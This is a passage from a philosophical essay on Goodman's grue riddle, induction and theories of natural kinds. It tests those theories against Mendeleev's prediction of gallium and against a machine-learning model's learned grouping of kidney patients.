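A realist can also point to a difference between green and grue that does not depend on anyone's vocabulary. An instrument that lights up for green stones needs only a light sensor, while one that lights up for grue stones also needs the date each stone was first examined. A grue speaker might say that the simpler instrument changes its behaviour in 2050, because among newly mined stones it will switch from picking out grue ones to bleen ones. But the instrument still needs no information about dates to do this.

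But the instrument cannot settle the matter before 2050. To expect the sensor to respond to green light in the same way after that date, we have to assume that its parts follow ordinary laws and not grue-like ones. So the realist can explain that the truth of the ordinary law would make "green" the right predicate to project, but this explanation gives no reason to believe that the law is true. Scientists would point out that, as far as they know, nothing else about atoms depends on the date when someone looks at them. That is a very good reason in practice, but it relies on generalisations that they have already chosen to project.

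### Is the argument circular?

The ordinary law and the grue-like law disagree only about emeralds that nobody has yet examined. Hume had asked more generally why we should expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones in any respect. The chemist cannot show by logic alone that her next sample of sodium will behave like the last twenty, because she can suppose without contradiction that it will not. She cannot show it from experience either without arguing in a circle, because the argument that induction will work in future since it has worked in the past is itself an induction.

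Kornblith took it as given that induction is reliable, and argued that natural kinds must exist because they explain its reliability. As Sankey points out, Kornblith was not trying to answer Hume. Sankey wanted to argue instead from the existence of kinds to the justification of induction. If the members of a kind share certain properties because of what they are, then unobserved members will have those properties too, and we are right to expect them. Sankey prefers Brian Ellis's stricter account, on which all members of a kind share the same essential properties, but a defender of Boyd could argue in much the same way.

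Sankey still has to explain how he can know that such kinds exist. He infers their existence as the best explanation of the success of science, but many philosophers regard inference to the best explanation as a form of induction. In 1997 he replied that inferring from observed platypuses to all platypuses is quite different from inferring from the success of science to the existence of kinds. He claimed only that he was not using the first sort of inference to justify itself, and left open whether his argument was circular in some deeper way.

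In a 2009 review that Sankey quotes at length, Stathis Psillos argued that one *ampliative* inference cannot justify another. An inference is ampliative if its conclusion goes beyond what its premises guarantee, and Hume's doubt applies to all such inferences. Psillos added that Sankey had distinguished good inductions from bad ones by whether they project essential or accidental properties. This would help only if there were an independent way to tell good inductions from bad ones. Goodman's riddle is a reason to doubt that there is, since someone who projects "grue" could claim that being grue is essential to emeralds.

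By then Sankey had adopted a defence from David Papineau, who distinguished two sorts of circular argument. A *premise-circular* argument includes its conclusion among its premises, as in "induction is reliable, so induction is reliable". A *rule-circular* argument uses a rule of inference to support that same rule. For example, someone might argue that induction has been reliable on many occasions and is therefore reliable in general. The premise doesn't state the conclusion, but only someone already willing to use induction will draw it.

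Rule-circular arguments can support bad rules as well as good ones. Bassford gives the example of counter-induction, the practice of expecting the future to be unlike the past. Counter-induction has a terrible record, so a person who follows it can conclude, by her own rule, that it will do well from now on. A defender of induction who accepts Papineau's rule-circular argument has to explain why the counter-inductivist's argument is unacceptable.

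Sankey later offered a different reply. He argued that natural kinds make induction reliable by themselves, and that inference to the best explanation is only how we discover that they do. He compared this to the difference between how a scientist comes to think of a theory and what justifies it.

This reply depends on *reliabilism*, the view that a reliable method justifies the beliefs it produces, even if the person using it cannot show that it is reliable. Sankey's opponents may insist that we also need a justified belief that induction is reliable. He answers that this demand resembles the controversial principle that knowing something requires knowing that you know it. Reliabilism has some appeal here, because a child who has burned her hand on a stove surely has good reason to avoid it the next day, although she has no theory of natural kinds.

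Bassford finds Sankey's reply unconvincing. It is of little use to someone who has to choose between two methods. Suppose one doctor projects from group 17 and another from group 17-bis. If a single disease process causes the decline and nothing changes on 1 January, the first doctor is using the more reliable method. If the hospitals change their blood analysers, the second doctor may be. Reliabilism implies that at most one of them is justified when their forecasts conflict, but it doesn't help either of them find out which. Both could repeat Sankey's argument, each claiming that the structure of the world makes their own method reliable.

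Sankey notes that Kornblith does not address the charge of circularity, and suggests that Kornblith might have dismissed it as Quine did. Quine admitted that his appeal to natural selection rests on induction, but he did not think this mattered because he denied that philosophy has to justify science from outside it. That is a reasonable attitude for someone who wants to understand how induction works, but it would not satisfy anyone who shares Hume's doubt.

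### Goodman's question and Hume's

The account does not answer Hume, if he was asking for a reason to trust induction that does not already depend on induction. Kornblith offered no such reason. Sankey's argument supports the claim that if the world contains the right kinds, inductions about them are reliable. Only a reliabilist can conclude from this that we are justified in making those inductions, and even a reliabilist has to assume that the world does contain the right kinds.

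The account does better with Goodman's question. Goodman thought it was misguided to demand a general justification of induction, and asked instead what distinguishes generalisations that are supported by their instances from those that aren't. Boyd and Kornblith answer that the difference is whether the world's causal structure sustains the generalisation. Their answer also explains why well-entrenched predicates so often lead to true predictions, which Goodman's own theory doesn't explain. People have probably kept using many of these predicates because they fit real causes.

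However, Goodman also wanted a rule for choosing between hypotheses before anyone examines the next emerald. Entrenchment provides one, because people can check how often others have projected a predicate. They can't check the causal structure of the world as directly. They have to infer it from observations, which requires some predicates they are already willing to project.

To find out whether one process lay behind group 17, the specialist would ask about scar tissue, blood flow and inflammation, terms doctors have long used to make predictions.

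## Does the account do without history altogether?

The terms "scar tissue" and "inflammation" have a *projection history*, a record of past use in inductions, because doctors have reasoned with them for generations. "Group 17" has no such record, but on the HPC account this does not affect the ground for projecting it. If slow scarring around the small blood vessels caused the sudden decline in all 900 patients, "group 17" would already be fit for projection when a doctor first used it in a forecast.

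Some history does matter to a natural kind. Two herds of horses belong to one species partly because they share ancestry, and doctors who act on a label can change what happens to the patients who receive it. But a record of predictions alone has no such effect. If doctors had made a thousand forecasts from "group 17" without acting on them, the patients' kidneys would have declined just the same.

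Boyd held that a kind is natural relative to a disciplinary matrix and that its effects must matter to theory or practice, so his account may seem to depend on human practice in another way. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, argues that an account centred on what helps humans make inductions is compatible with conventionalism about kinds but not with traditional realism. If he is right, people's interests help determine which clusters count as natural kinds. Projectibility would still not depend on past predictions. Kidney specialists' interest in sudden decline explains why they would want a word for group 17, but it does not affect whether the next member's kidneys fail.

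### Boyd's seven steps

Warrant is harder to separate from history. In 1991 Boyd set out a seven-step argument for scientific realism, the view that science gives us approximate knowledge of unobservable things such as atoms. Much of it is about how scientists decide what is projectible, a word he applied to whole theories as well as to predicates.

Step 1 consists of the four conditions described earlier, under which data substantially support a theory. These conditions require researchers to deal only with projectible rivals and with the artefacts that projectible theories suggest. Without some such limit, researchers could never finish, because any set of data fits infinitely many theories. The hospital records fit the theory that scarring causes the decline in group 17, but they would also fit some sufficiently complicated rule about the patients' dates of birth.

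Scientists shorten the list by judging how plausible each theory is in light of the best-confirmed theories they already have (step 2). Kidney specialists know that scarring destroys the kidney's filters and that the remaining filters can work harder for a time, so they can infer that a patient's test results might hold steady for years and then drop. Nothing they know would lead them to expect this from a date of birth.

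In step 3 Boyd claimed that these judgements depend on what the background theories imply about unobservable things, as well as on the observations they predict. For example, Hendrik Lorentz's version of the ether theory and Einstein's special relativity predict the same results for experiments with light, rods and clocks. But a physicist who believed in the ether could reasonably expect some undiscovered force to reveal how fast the Earth moves through it, while a follower of Einstein would find this far-fetched. So two background theories can predict all the same observations and still make different new theories plausible.

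New evidence can also overturn a judgement of plausibility (step 4). Until the 1980s most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, so they gave little attention to the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Then Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found bacteria living there, which made the theory plausible.

Boyd concluded that judgements of projectibility rest on experience, and that they make science more reliable only if the background theories contain real knowledge (step 5). He added that this knowledge goes beyond what the theories imply about observations (step 6). He thought the best explanation is that scientists already know something about unobservable things and reason inductively from it (step 7).

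On this argument, a doctor can be entitled to use "group 17" even if it has no projection history, but the theories she judges it by need a history of inquiry. Those theories are accepted because data supported them, and the data could do so only because earlier scientists had judged the theories projectible in light of still earlier ones.

Boyd did not think this chain ended in a rule we can justify without experience. If every induction relies on a judgement of projectibility, and every such judgement rests on experience, then no such rule exists. He held that sciences always rely on background knowledge, rejecting the suggestion that statistical techniques replace it as a science matures. This applies directly to the model's test score. Statistics can give a margin of error for new patients drawn at random from the same population, but they do not settle whether a woman at another hospital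 is like those patients in the relevant ways.

### Induction about induction

Boyd expected sophisticated empiricists, who doubt that we have knowledge of unobservable things, to accept everything up to step 6. They can replace step 7 with an appeal to *second-order induction*, which is induction about which inductions work. Chemists have repeatedly found that one or two pure samples of a compound are enough to establish its melting point. They have also found that a mineral's colour often varies from sample to sample. A chemist who makes a new compound can therefore project its melting point from a single sample, even though no one has ever used the compound's name in a prediction.

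This resembles the inheritance of entrenchment that Goodman allowed, except that it depends on whether the earlier predictions came true.

Realists can reply that a record of success is less useful without an explanation of it. Some compounds form two types of crystal, which melt at different temperatures. A chemist who knows how molecules pack together may suspect that a new compound does this before she makes a mistake. A chemist who has only the record must wait for mistakes with similar compounds, and also needs a way to decide which compounds are similar. Even so, the empiricist version is attractive for new concepts, because it could give people a reason to rely on a concept they cannot explain.

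### Inductions that need no judgement

Kornblith's account relies less on judgements of plausibility, since he held that people's natural ways of inferring suit a world of kinds. This view of human reasoning was unpopular. Kornblith began his chapter on the subject with failings that psychologists had reported since the early 1970s: people draw confident conclusions about whole populations from tiny samples, judge how likely an event is by how easily they remember similar ones, and keep their beliefs after losing all the evidence for them. He thought this picture one-sided, and repeated a question that a colleague had put to two of the psychologists: "If we're so dumb, how come we made it to the moon?"

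Generalising about platypuses from a tiny sample does little harm, however, and on Sankey's reliabilism it can be justified without any belief about kinds. Boyd similarly thought that premises and inferences contribute to knowledge by helping to produce beliefs reliably, so he could treat both the scientist's judgement of plausibility and a well-adapted habit as ways to make induction reliable.

A habit of this sort still has a history, which Quine traced to natural selection. In a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he added that our sense of similarity changes as a person matures, and that standards drawn from theoretical science eventually replace it. This suggests that Boyd's chain of background theories might have begun with habits that had served people's ancestors well enough. People used these habits to form crude theories, then used the theories to correct the habits.

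### An element with no known samples

In 1871 chemists knew of no element with an atomic weight between those of zinc (65) and arsenic (75). Mendeleev (1871), in *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, argued that two were missing. He called one *eka-aluminium* because it belonged one place below aluminium in his table. Nobody had seen a sample of it, so the predicate "is eka-aluminium" had no observed instances, let alone a projection history.

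Mendeleev derived the properties of eka-aluminium from those of its neighbours. For example, the atomic volume (atomic weight divided by density) of zinc was 9 and that of arsenic was 14, so he put eka-aluminium at 11.5 and the other missing element between them at 13. He estimated eka-aluminium's atomic weight at about 68 in a similar way. Dividing 68 by 11.5 gives a density of 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre, and he predicted about 6.0.

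The French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran found the element in a zinc ore in 1875 and named it gallium. According to the US Geological Survey, he identified it by spectroscopy, the study of the light a substance gives off or absorbs. He was not looking for eka-aluminium and did not know it had been predicted. STEM Learning (2016) gives his first figure for its density as 4.9, though other accounts give 4.7. Mendeleev persuaded him to check, and he arrived at 5.9.

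| Property | Mendeleev's prediction | Modern value for gallium |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | about 68 | 69.7 |
| Density (g/cm³) | about 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Atomic volume | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| Atoms in the oxide | 2 of metal to 3 of oxygen | 2 of metal to 3 of oxygen |

The predicate was new, but the chemistry that Mendeleev used was not. In 1889 Mendeleev, in a lecture also called *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, described the law as a direct outcome of generalisations and facts that chemists had accumulated by 1870. One of the things he needed was a correct set of atomic weights. Chemists had often used a different set of numbers, called equivalents, which gave calcium 20 where the atomic weight was 40. Both sets gave the right proportions in which elements combine, since 40 grams of calcium to 16 of oxygen is the same ratio as 20 to 8. But only the atomic weights revealed the pattern:

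| Pair of neighbouring elements | Atomic weights | Equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium and calcium | 39, 40 | 39, 20 |
| Rubidium and strontium | 85, 87 | 85, 43.5 |
| Caesium and barium | 133, 137 | 133, 68.5 |

This is close to what Boyd had in mind in step 3. Two descriptions of unobservable atoms agreed on the weights chemists measured in these reactions, but one made a new generalisation plausible while the other made it hard to see.

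Empiricists can also cite this case. Mendeleev knew of no mechanism that would make the properties of elements recur, and said in 1889 that "we do not comprehend the rationale of the periodic law". Physicists explained the law only in the twentieth century, by the arrangement of electrons in atoms. Before then, chemists had to rely on the law's agreement with the elements they knew.

Akeroyd (2010), in *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev’s successful predictions*, presents evidence that Lecoq de Boisbaudran had himself predicted that gallium might exist, using an older method based on *triads*, sets of three similar elements whose weights follow a simple pattern. Akeroyd concludes that the discovery of gallium was not independent support for the periodic system, and finds better support in Mendeleev's doubling of uranium's atomic weight from 120 to 240. If Lecoq de Boisbaudran did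 predict gallium from triads, the expectation of it had an even longer history than the periodic law.

The gallium case shows that people can have good reason to project a predicate on its first use. It doesn't prove that Boyd was right, because Goodman could accept the case too. "Is eka-aluminium" might inherit entrenchment from well-established predicates about elements.

The same background chemistry could also mislead. Mendeleev's law implied that tellurium had a lower atomic weight than iodine, so he rejected the accepted value of 128 for tellurium. By 1889 the chemist Bohuslav Brauner had measured it at about 125, and Mendeleev counted this among the law's successes. The modern values are 127.6 for tellurium and 126.9 for iodine, so the old figure was nearly right. An element's place in the table depends on the electric charge of its nucleus, which usually but not always rises with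 atomic weight.

Mendeleev's method also failed for some properties and some parts of the table. Aluminium melts at 660°C and indium, the element below gallium, at 157°C, but gallium melts at about 30°C, so anyone who interpolated its melting point would have been badly wrong. In 1904 Mendeleev noticed that the ratio between the weights of neighbouring noble gases grew as the gases became lighter, from 1.56 for xenon and krypton to 9.5 for argon and helium. He extrapolated to a ratio of 23.6 and predicted a gas with an atomic weight of 0.17, which does not exist. Stewart (2019), in *Mendeleev's predictions*, nevertheless judges that Mendeleev's successes outweigh his failures.

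Mendeleev had no samples of eka-aluminium and relied on a body of theory. The hospitals are in the opposite position with Group 17, because they have 900 patients but no theory.

### The model's own history

An engineer might object that group 17 does have a projection history, because the model has been projecting from it throughout training. Suppose the model went through the records 20 times and made five yearly forecasts per patient each time. It would have made 90,000 forecasts for the 900 patients in group 17. After each batch, the training program compared the forecasts with the patients' actual outcomes and adjusted the numbers inside the model, called weights, to reduce the errors. Language models learn in much the same way, by predicting unseen text from text they have already seen.

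This history is better than entrenchment in one respect, because errors count against a grouping. A *learned concept*, an internal pattern that a trained system uses to group cases and make predictions, is likely to fade if it keeps making the forecasts worse. But the figure of 90,000 is misleading. The forecasts concern only 900 people, and after the first pass the program has already adjusted the model to fit what happened to them, so later successes may partly reflect memorization. The grouping also took time to form, so many of the early forecasts did not come from group 17 at all. Forecasts for patients whose records the engineers held back are a much better test than forecasts from the twentieth pass through the same files.

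Even a long run of correct forecasts can reflect how people collected the data. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) gives the example of police forces that use arrest records to predict where crimes will happen and decide where to send officers. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but one has twice as many patrols and therefore twice as many arrests. A model trained on the arrests will predict more crime in that district, so police will send more officers there and make more arrests, and the forecasts will seem to come true.

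Both this paper and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connect machine learning with Goodman's riddle. Since data alone do not favour "green" over "grue", a model's design must partly explain why it generalises in one way and not another. For example, engineers often discourage very large weights during training, and *Modelling Language* (2024) explains that this helps to stop a model from fitting every feature of its training data. Such preferences are the nearest thing a model has to Kornblith's native tendencies. They too have a history, since engineers have generally kept the designs that worked well on earlier problems, which is a form of second-order induction.

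### Concepts from human text

A model trained on clinic notes also learns from the doctors who wrote them. If the notes often mention "protein in the urine" together with "high blood pressure", the model can learn an association that doctors established long ago. Its concepts might then inherit some warrant from human concepts, much as a medical student's do.

How much it inherits depends on what the model has learned from the text. *Modelling Language* discusses an objection it attributes to Veres, that language models are only "corpus models", a way of exploring their training texts. If this is true, a model's concepts will stay close to those of the people who wrote the texts, and group 17 may be little more than a pattern in how doctors write. *Modelling Language* rejects the objection, arguing that it puts too much weight on the immediate task of predicting text. To do well on new text,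 a model may have to capture the rules of the language that produced it.

That argument is about language, so kidneys need a separate one. A model could learn how doctors write about a disease without learning what causes it. If it does learn about the disease itself, it may find groupings that doctors have missed, but then the doctors' experience gives less reason to trust those groupings. Building a new concept from familiar ones, as with "grue", does not make it trustworthy.

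### A background theory that nobody can read

The model may also have something like Boyd's background theories. While learning to predict many diseases, it might have formed internal patterns that correspond to blood flow, scarring and the effects of drugs. Group 17 might fit these patterns so well that the model could have learned it from 50 patients instead of 900. This would resemble how Mendeleev used the known elements to place an unknown one.

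These patterns are a theory only in a loose sense, because Boyd was writing about theories that scientists state and argue over. But he thought background theories mattered because the knowledge in them makes induction reliable, and knowledge may not need to be in sentences to do this. If reliability is enough, the model's forecasts could have whatever warrant reliability confers, even if the specialist had no idea why group 17 was a plausible grouping.

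She could not work it out from the forecasts alone. Two models might make the same forecast for every patient so far yet contain quite different internal patterns, just as Lorentz and Einstein predicted the same observations from different theories. The models could then make different forecasts for a patient with an unfamiliar combination of illnesses, or adopt different groupings when trained on new data.

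If no one can judge whether a claim about group 17 is plausible, no one can tell which rival hypotheses and artefacts to rule out, so the 900 cases do not give people the substantial support that Boyd describes. More patients from the same hospitals would not fix this. A reliabilist may reply that the specialist is justified anyway if she follows a reliable model, but that does not help her decide whether to follow it.

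Second-order induction gives her some evidence. Suppose hospitals have followed up 40 earlier groups that models of this type found and that doctors could not explain. For 34 of them, the forecasts proved accurate at hospitals that had contributed no training data. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule adds one to the successes and two to the trials, so the probability that forecasts for the next such group will also prove accurate is 35/42, or about 83%. This calculation doesn't require anyone to understand group 17, and checking the earlier forecasts required only ordinary blood tests.

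The difficulty is choosing the right comparison. Suppose only five of the 40 groups had fewer than 1,000 members, as group 17 does, and the forecasts held up for two of them. The same rule now gives 3/7, or about 43%. To choose between 83% and 43%, someone has to judge whether group size is relevant. This is again a judgement of plausibility, and it needs background knowledge, though of statistics and machine learning instead of kidneys. People may well have that knowledge even when they cannot read the model's knowledge.

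If the hospitals settled on the higher figure, they would have a fairly good reason to expect a sudden decline in the 52-year-old woman, even without knowing of any process in the kidneys that links her to the other 900.

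## Must there be a mechanism, or is a stable cluster enough?

The forecasts for group 17 might stay accurate at new hospitals even if nobody knows of a process behind them, or even if there isn't one. Gold is the usual example of a kind that supports good predictions without a sustaining mechanism. Someone who learns that a ring is pure gold can predict that it will melt at 1,337 K (1,064°C) and that each cubic centimetre of it weighs 19.3 grams. The ring is gold because each of its atoms has 79 protons, which is a structure rather than a process.

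### Protons are not a process

De Canson counts something as a mechanism only if its parts produce a result by what they do. Atoms do contain mechanisms in this sense, such as the one that makes heated sodium give off yellow light. But that mechanism produces only one of sodium's properties. It does not keep all those properties together the way interbreeding keeps the horses in a population alike.

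Elementary particles are a harder case for the view that a natural kind needs a mechanism. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, gives the example of the up quark, one of the particles inside a proton. It has a spin of ½, a charge of ⅔ and a baryon number of ⅓, and none of these properties derives from the others. It may simply be a law of nature that they occur together.

Boyd's full definition partly answers the objection, because it also covers properties that favour one another, as having 79 protons favours gold's density and melting point. This doesn't help with quarks, whose spin and charge do not bring each other about. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) point out in *Scientific kinds* that Boyd also let people read "mechanism" metaphorically, so that almost anything that makes properties recur together would count. A law about quarks might then qualify, but calling it a mechanism would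 add little to the claim that there is some reason for the pattern.

According to *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* (Khalidi 2015), Boyd thought the HPC account fits at most the natural kinds of sciences such as biology, geology and psychology. If so, gold is not a counterexample to the account. But "gold" is still projectible, so something other than a sustaining mechanism must explain why, and the same thing might explain why "horse" is projectible too.

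### An essence in every member

Cases like gold suit the view of Brian Ellis, which Sankey relied on when he argued that kinds justify induction. On this view, all members of a kind share an essence, usually a microscopic structure, and their other typical properties follow from it. If nothing could be gold without the structure that gives gold its melting point, a chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample can safely predict that of the next. Where the members of a kind do share such an essence, no rival account supports predictions as strong.

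Khalidi thinks that even gold is less tidy than this. Many of its properties depend on the number of neutrons in each atom as well as the number of protons, and most combinations decay too quickly to show the properties we associate with gold. So an atom must have 79 protons to be gold, but those protons are not enough to produce all of gold's other properties. Ellis could perhaps add the neutrons to the essence.

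Living things are a more serious problem. According to Valero's *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds* (2023), Ellis accepted that the boundaries between neighbouring species are arbitrary if evolution is gradual. Slater's *Less Work for Theories of Natural Kinds* describes how another essentialist, T. E. Wilkerson, went further and concluded that the real kinds are often much narrower than species and that some may have only one member. This saves the definition but gives up many inductions about animals, because a kind with one member has no others to make predictions about. If each patient in group 17 had a separate essence, the specialist could learn nothing about the woman of 52 from the other patients.

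### Causes without a mechanism

Khalidi keeps Boyd's idea that causes make predicates projectible, but he drops the mechanism and the homeostasis. He divides a kind's properties into *core* properties and the *derivative* properties they cause. Gold's core properties are its numbers of protons and neutrons. These determine, for example, how large the atom is and how much energy it takes to remove an electron. When many such atoms come together under the right conditions, they form a metal that is malleable and has a melting point, properties that no single atom has.

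Khalidi pictures this as a network of arrows from causes to effects. A natural kind is usually a point from which many arrows lead out, so a good kind needs core properties that together cause many others. This explains why we can infer gold's melting point from its colour and malleability although neither causes it, since the same core properties cause all three. It also allows kinds to be projectible in different ways. "Gold" supports many predictions, some of which hold only at a certain pressure. "Electron" supports fewer, because electrons have few properties beyond charge, mass and spin, but those three are very strictly correlated.

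Projectibility may not need causal links between the properties themselves. Khalidi imagines a billionaire whose factory makes useless plastic widgets on a whim, each with a mass of 1.123 kilograms and a length of 10.456 centimetres. He grants that someone who found an object with exactly this mass and length might be entitled to infer that it was plastic. But he doubts that the widgets are a natural kind, because none of these properties causes any of the others and together they have no further regular effects.

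He may be right about natural kinds, but the inference is still good as long as the factory follows the same blueprint. The blueprint grounds the inference because it causes all three properties. A hospital's prescribing policy could make "group 17" projectible in the same way until someone changed the policy.

Khalidi accepts that his account does not hold at the most fundamental level. The core properties of quarks seem to occur together as a brute fact, with no further explanation. He sees no reason to expect this of anything less fundamental.

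### A thermostat with bad wiring

If some properties can stay together for no further reason, perhaps we should ask only whether they stay together. Slater takes this view, arguing that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a cluster to be useful for induction.

His guest room has a thermostat, which is a clear example of a homeostatic mechanism. If the wiring is faulty, the thermostat keeps cutting out and his guests complain about the temperature. He could build a robot to switch it back on, but then he would need to know what keeps the robot working. The thermostat explains the steady temperature only if it is likely to stay on, and any mechanism added to keep it on must itself be likely to keep working.

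A cluster can also become less useful while its mechanism works perfectly. At the invented clinic where 5% of patients had the mechanism, a patient with three signs had a 77% chance of showing the fourth. If we change only the share of patients who have the mechanism, that chance changes too:

| Patients with the mechanism | Chance of a fourth sign after three |
|---|---|
| 5% | 77% |
| 1% | 69% |
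| 0.1% | 34% |

A doctor who moved from the first clinic to the last and kept using her old figure would badly overestimate the chance.

To argue that mechanisms are not necessary, Slater discusses two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, which are almost indistinguishable but do not interbreed. He suggests that they are alike because they share ancestors and little has happened since to make them differ, not because some process keeps them alike. A defender of Boyd might answer that reproduction is such a process, since it copies traits from parents to offspring. Slater calls this ad hoc, because reproduction also produces the variation that evolution needs. He seems to dismiss the answer too quickly, since Boyd asked only for processes that tend to maintain the properties, and copying most traits accurately does that even if natural selection sometimes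 outpaces it.

### Stable under which changes?

A fair roulette wheel might land on red fifty times in a row, but that would be no reason to bet on red again. Slater therefore needs a kind of stability that a run of luck lacks. He compares a good cluster to a clique of five friends. Anyone who sees three of them at the mall can expect the other two to be there, even if they all leave soon after. Similarly, a patient may recover and lose every property in a cluster without making the cluster less stable.

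Write C for having the cluster, S for having some smaller set of its properties, and p for a change in the circumstances. The cluster has what Slater calls *cliquish stability* if, for many choices of S:

if p were the case, P(C | S) would still be high

The same must be true when one change comes on top of another. Slater considers only changes that meet three conditions:

- They do not contradict the links between S and C, since no pattern could survive the assumption that it had gone.
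- They do not break the laws of nature.
- They are relevant to the field that uses the cluster.

Slater explains relevance with an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. Anthropologists have held that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A, because nobody in the small band that crossed from Siberia happened to carry the variant for type B. A slightly warmer winter 12,000 years ago might have changed this, but an emergency room doctor doesn't need to consider that possibility. She needs to know what would have happened if she had given a transfusion sooner or mixed it differently, because she can do so next time. The generalisation is stable under changes like these.

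A cluster can therefore be a natural kind for medicine but not for evolutionary biology. Realists may find this hard to accept, but people can still be wrong about whether a cluster is stable enough for a given field.

For group 17, the relevant changes include a move to another hospital, a new blood analyser and a new prescribing policy. If the decline came from stopping a drug after three years, the cluster would not survive a change of policy, so it would rightly fail Slater's test. But the hospitals' past records can't show what a new policy would do. A known mechanism would give the specialist a basis for predicting that. If scar tissue is destroying the kidney's filters, for instance, it will go on doing so whichever machine analyses the blood. Slater agrees that finding a mechanism may be an important part of establishing whether a cluster is stable, but his definition doesn't require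 one.

Stability explains little about why a predicate is projectible. Calling a cluster stable means claiming that things with some of its properties would also have the rest, which is very close to calling the predicate projectible. Peter Lipton, whom Slater quotes, asked why a world in which essences hold clusters together should be easier to learn about than one in which the clusters are stable for no reason. It would not be easier if we already knew which clusters were stable. But we usually don't know, and looking for a cause can help us find out.

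The clique may also be the wrong picture of group 17. Valero describes Manolo Martínez's alternative, in which Peg, Ralph and Quinn are in a tense love triangle. If we see one of them at the mall, we learn nothing about the other two, but if we see two, we know the third will stay away. Martínez thinks that some kinds in genetics and neuroscience work like this, with much of the information in the combination. Group 17 may be similar, since no single test result distinguishes it. Suppose each of two blood readings is high in half of all patients, independently of the other, and kidney function falls if exactly one is high but not otherwise. Given either reading alone, the chance of a decline is still 50%, but given both, we know whether it will happen.

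### If "natural" just means "projectible"

Sören Häggqvist proposed in 2005 that a kind is natural if it is projectible, with no further condition. Valero defends a version of this view called *bare projectibilism*, on which a category is more natural the more predictions it supports and the fewer exceptions those predictions have. "Tiger" ranks high, "pet" lower and "discovered on a Tuesday" near the bottom. The view allows for essences, mechanisms, cliques and love triangles, and Häggqvist allowed that some clusters may have no cause.

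Valero tests the view on tennessine, the element with 117 protons. The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer had argued that tennessine is a natural kind with little inductive power, since chemists had made only six atoms of it, each lasting less than a second. Valero replies that Spencer confuses what people have been able to learn about a kind with the inductions it would support. Chemists use models to predict that tennessine is solid under standard conditions and melts somewhere between 350 and 550°C. On this view, a category is projectible if its properties tend to occur together, whether or not anyone makes the predictions. A concept with no record of use could therefore be highly natural.

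But bare projectibilism cannot explain why any concept is projectible. If "natural" means "projectible", then saying that "group 17" is projectible because group 17 is a natural kind explains nothing. Adding that the properties tend to occur together doesn't help, because being an emerald and being grue have also occurred together in every case so far. Valero offers a theory of naturalness, and this is not a fault in such a theory, but the theory leaves open what makes a concept projectible.

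### Kinds that biologists use

Ereshefsky and Reydon object that the HPC account leaves out many kinds that scientists use. Microbiologists, for example, commonly sort bacteria into species by a genetic marker, by the overall similarity of their DNA and by their observable traits. They usually require about 70% similarity on a standard DNA test, because at that level genetic and observable similarities tend to coincide. They want stable groups that are easy to identify, and make no claim about what causes the similarities. Biologists also define genes partly by their function, although the same stretch of DNA can have different functions in different cells.

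Boyd's account can also include kinds that biologists reject. Just after a population splits in two, the animals in the two groups may still be almost identical. Biologists who classify by ancestry may already count two species, but there would be only one under an account based on similar properties.

A defender of Boyd could reply that bacteria have shared causes whether or not microbiologists look for them. Ereshefsky and Reydon do not deny that causes are at work in bacteria, but they consider this reply a philosophical addition to the science. They are probably right about microbiologists' aims, but shared genes must be a large part of why one bacterium's traits are a guide to another's.

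Their own test applies to the whole practice of classifying. Its rules for sorting things must serve its aims, its principles must be empirically testable, and it must extend its classifications successfully compared with its rivals. The theory of phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released, was also testable, so they added the last condition to exclude failures like it. This condition makes the test depend on history again, because a new grouping has no successes to compare. They also deny that natural kinds have to support induction, so their test isn't meant to identify what makes a predicate projectible.

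### Deficiencies, fractures and diseases

De Canson accepts that some natural kinds have no mechanism, but argues that diseases do. One of the two apparent exceptions she considers is iron deficiency, which is a state rather than a mechanism. She replies that a slight deficiency often causes no symptoms and is not a disease. The deficiency becomes part of a disease, iron deficiency anaemia, when it sets off the disease's mechanism: the lack of iron reduces haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, so less oxygen reaches the tissues and the patient becomes tired, dizzy and short of breath.

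A fracture is also a state, and the break seems enough to explain the pain and the X-ray. De Canson replies that doctors do not call injuries diseases. That may be right about the word "disease", but "has a broken thigh bone" is a very projectible predicate. So even in medicine, some good predictions rest on a state that patients share rather than on a mechanism that maintains a cluster.

Group 17 looks more like the anaemia than the fracture. Its members' kidneys worked steadily for three years and then failed quickly, and a state that merely persisted would not explain that change. The pattern is also unlikely to be a brute fact like the properties of a quark. If it is stable, something probably causes it, though the cause could be a hospital's policy instead of a process in the kidneys.

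The table shows what each view would require of the group. One set of patients could meet more than one of these requirements.

| View | What would have to be true of group 17 | Evidence that would meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd's HPC account | Its properties favour one another, or a shared process maintains them | Tissue samples with the same scarring at every hospital, and a slower decline when a drug reduces the scarring |
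| Ellis's essences, as Sankey uses them | All its members and nobody else have the same inner structure, and the decline follows from it | A molecular feature that every member has and no other patient has, with proof that it leads to the decline |
| Khalidi's causal networks | A few core properties cause many of the others | Trials in which changing a core property changes the later test results while other causes stay the same |
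| Slater's stable clusters | Patients with some of its properties would probably have the rest, even after changes that matter to medicine | Forecasts that stay accurate with new hospitals, blood analysers and prescribing policies |
| Valero's bare projectibilism | Membership supports many predictions with few exceptions | Accurate forecasts of several different outcomes in new patients |
| Ereshefsky and Reydon's test of classifications | It belongs to a testable classification that serves its aims and does better than its rivals | A record of classifying new patients more successfully than doctors' existing categories do |

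## What settles which mechanism a concept tracks?

Even if tissue samples from all 900 patients in group 17 showed the same scarring, the model's grouping might still depend on what the hospitals prescribed rather than on the scarring. The grouping *tracks* the scarring only if the scarring regulates its use, so that the model tends to apply it to patients affected by the scarring. Boyd's theory of reference explains how this kind of regulation can happen with scientific terms.

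### Reference without a definition

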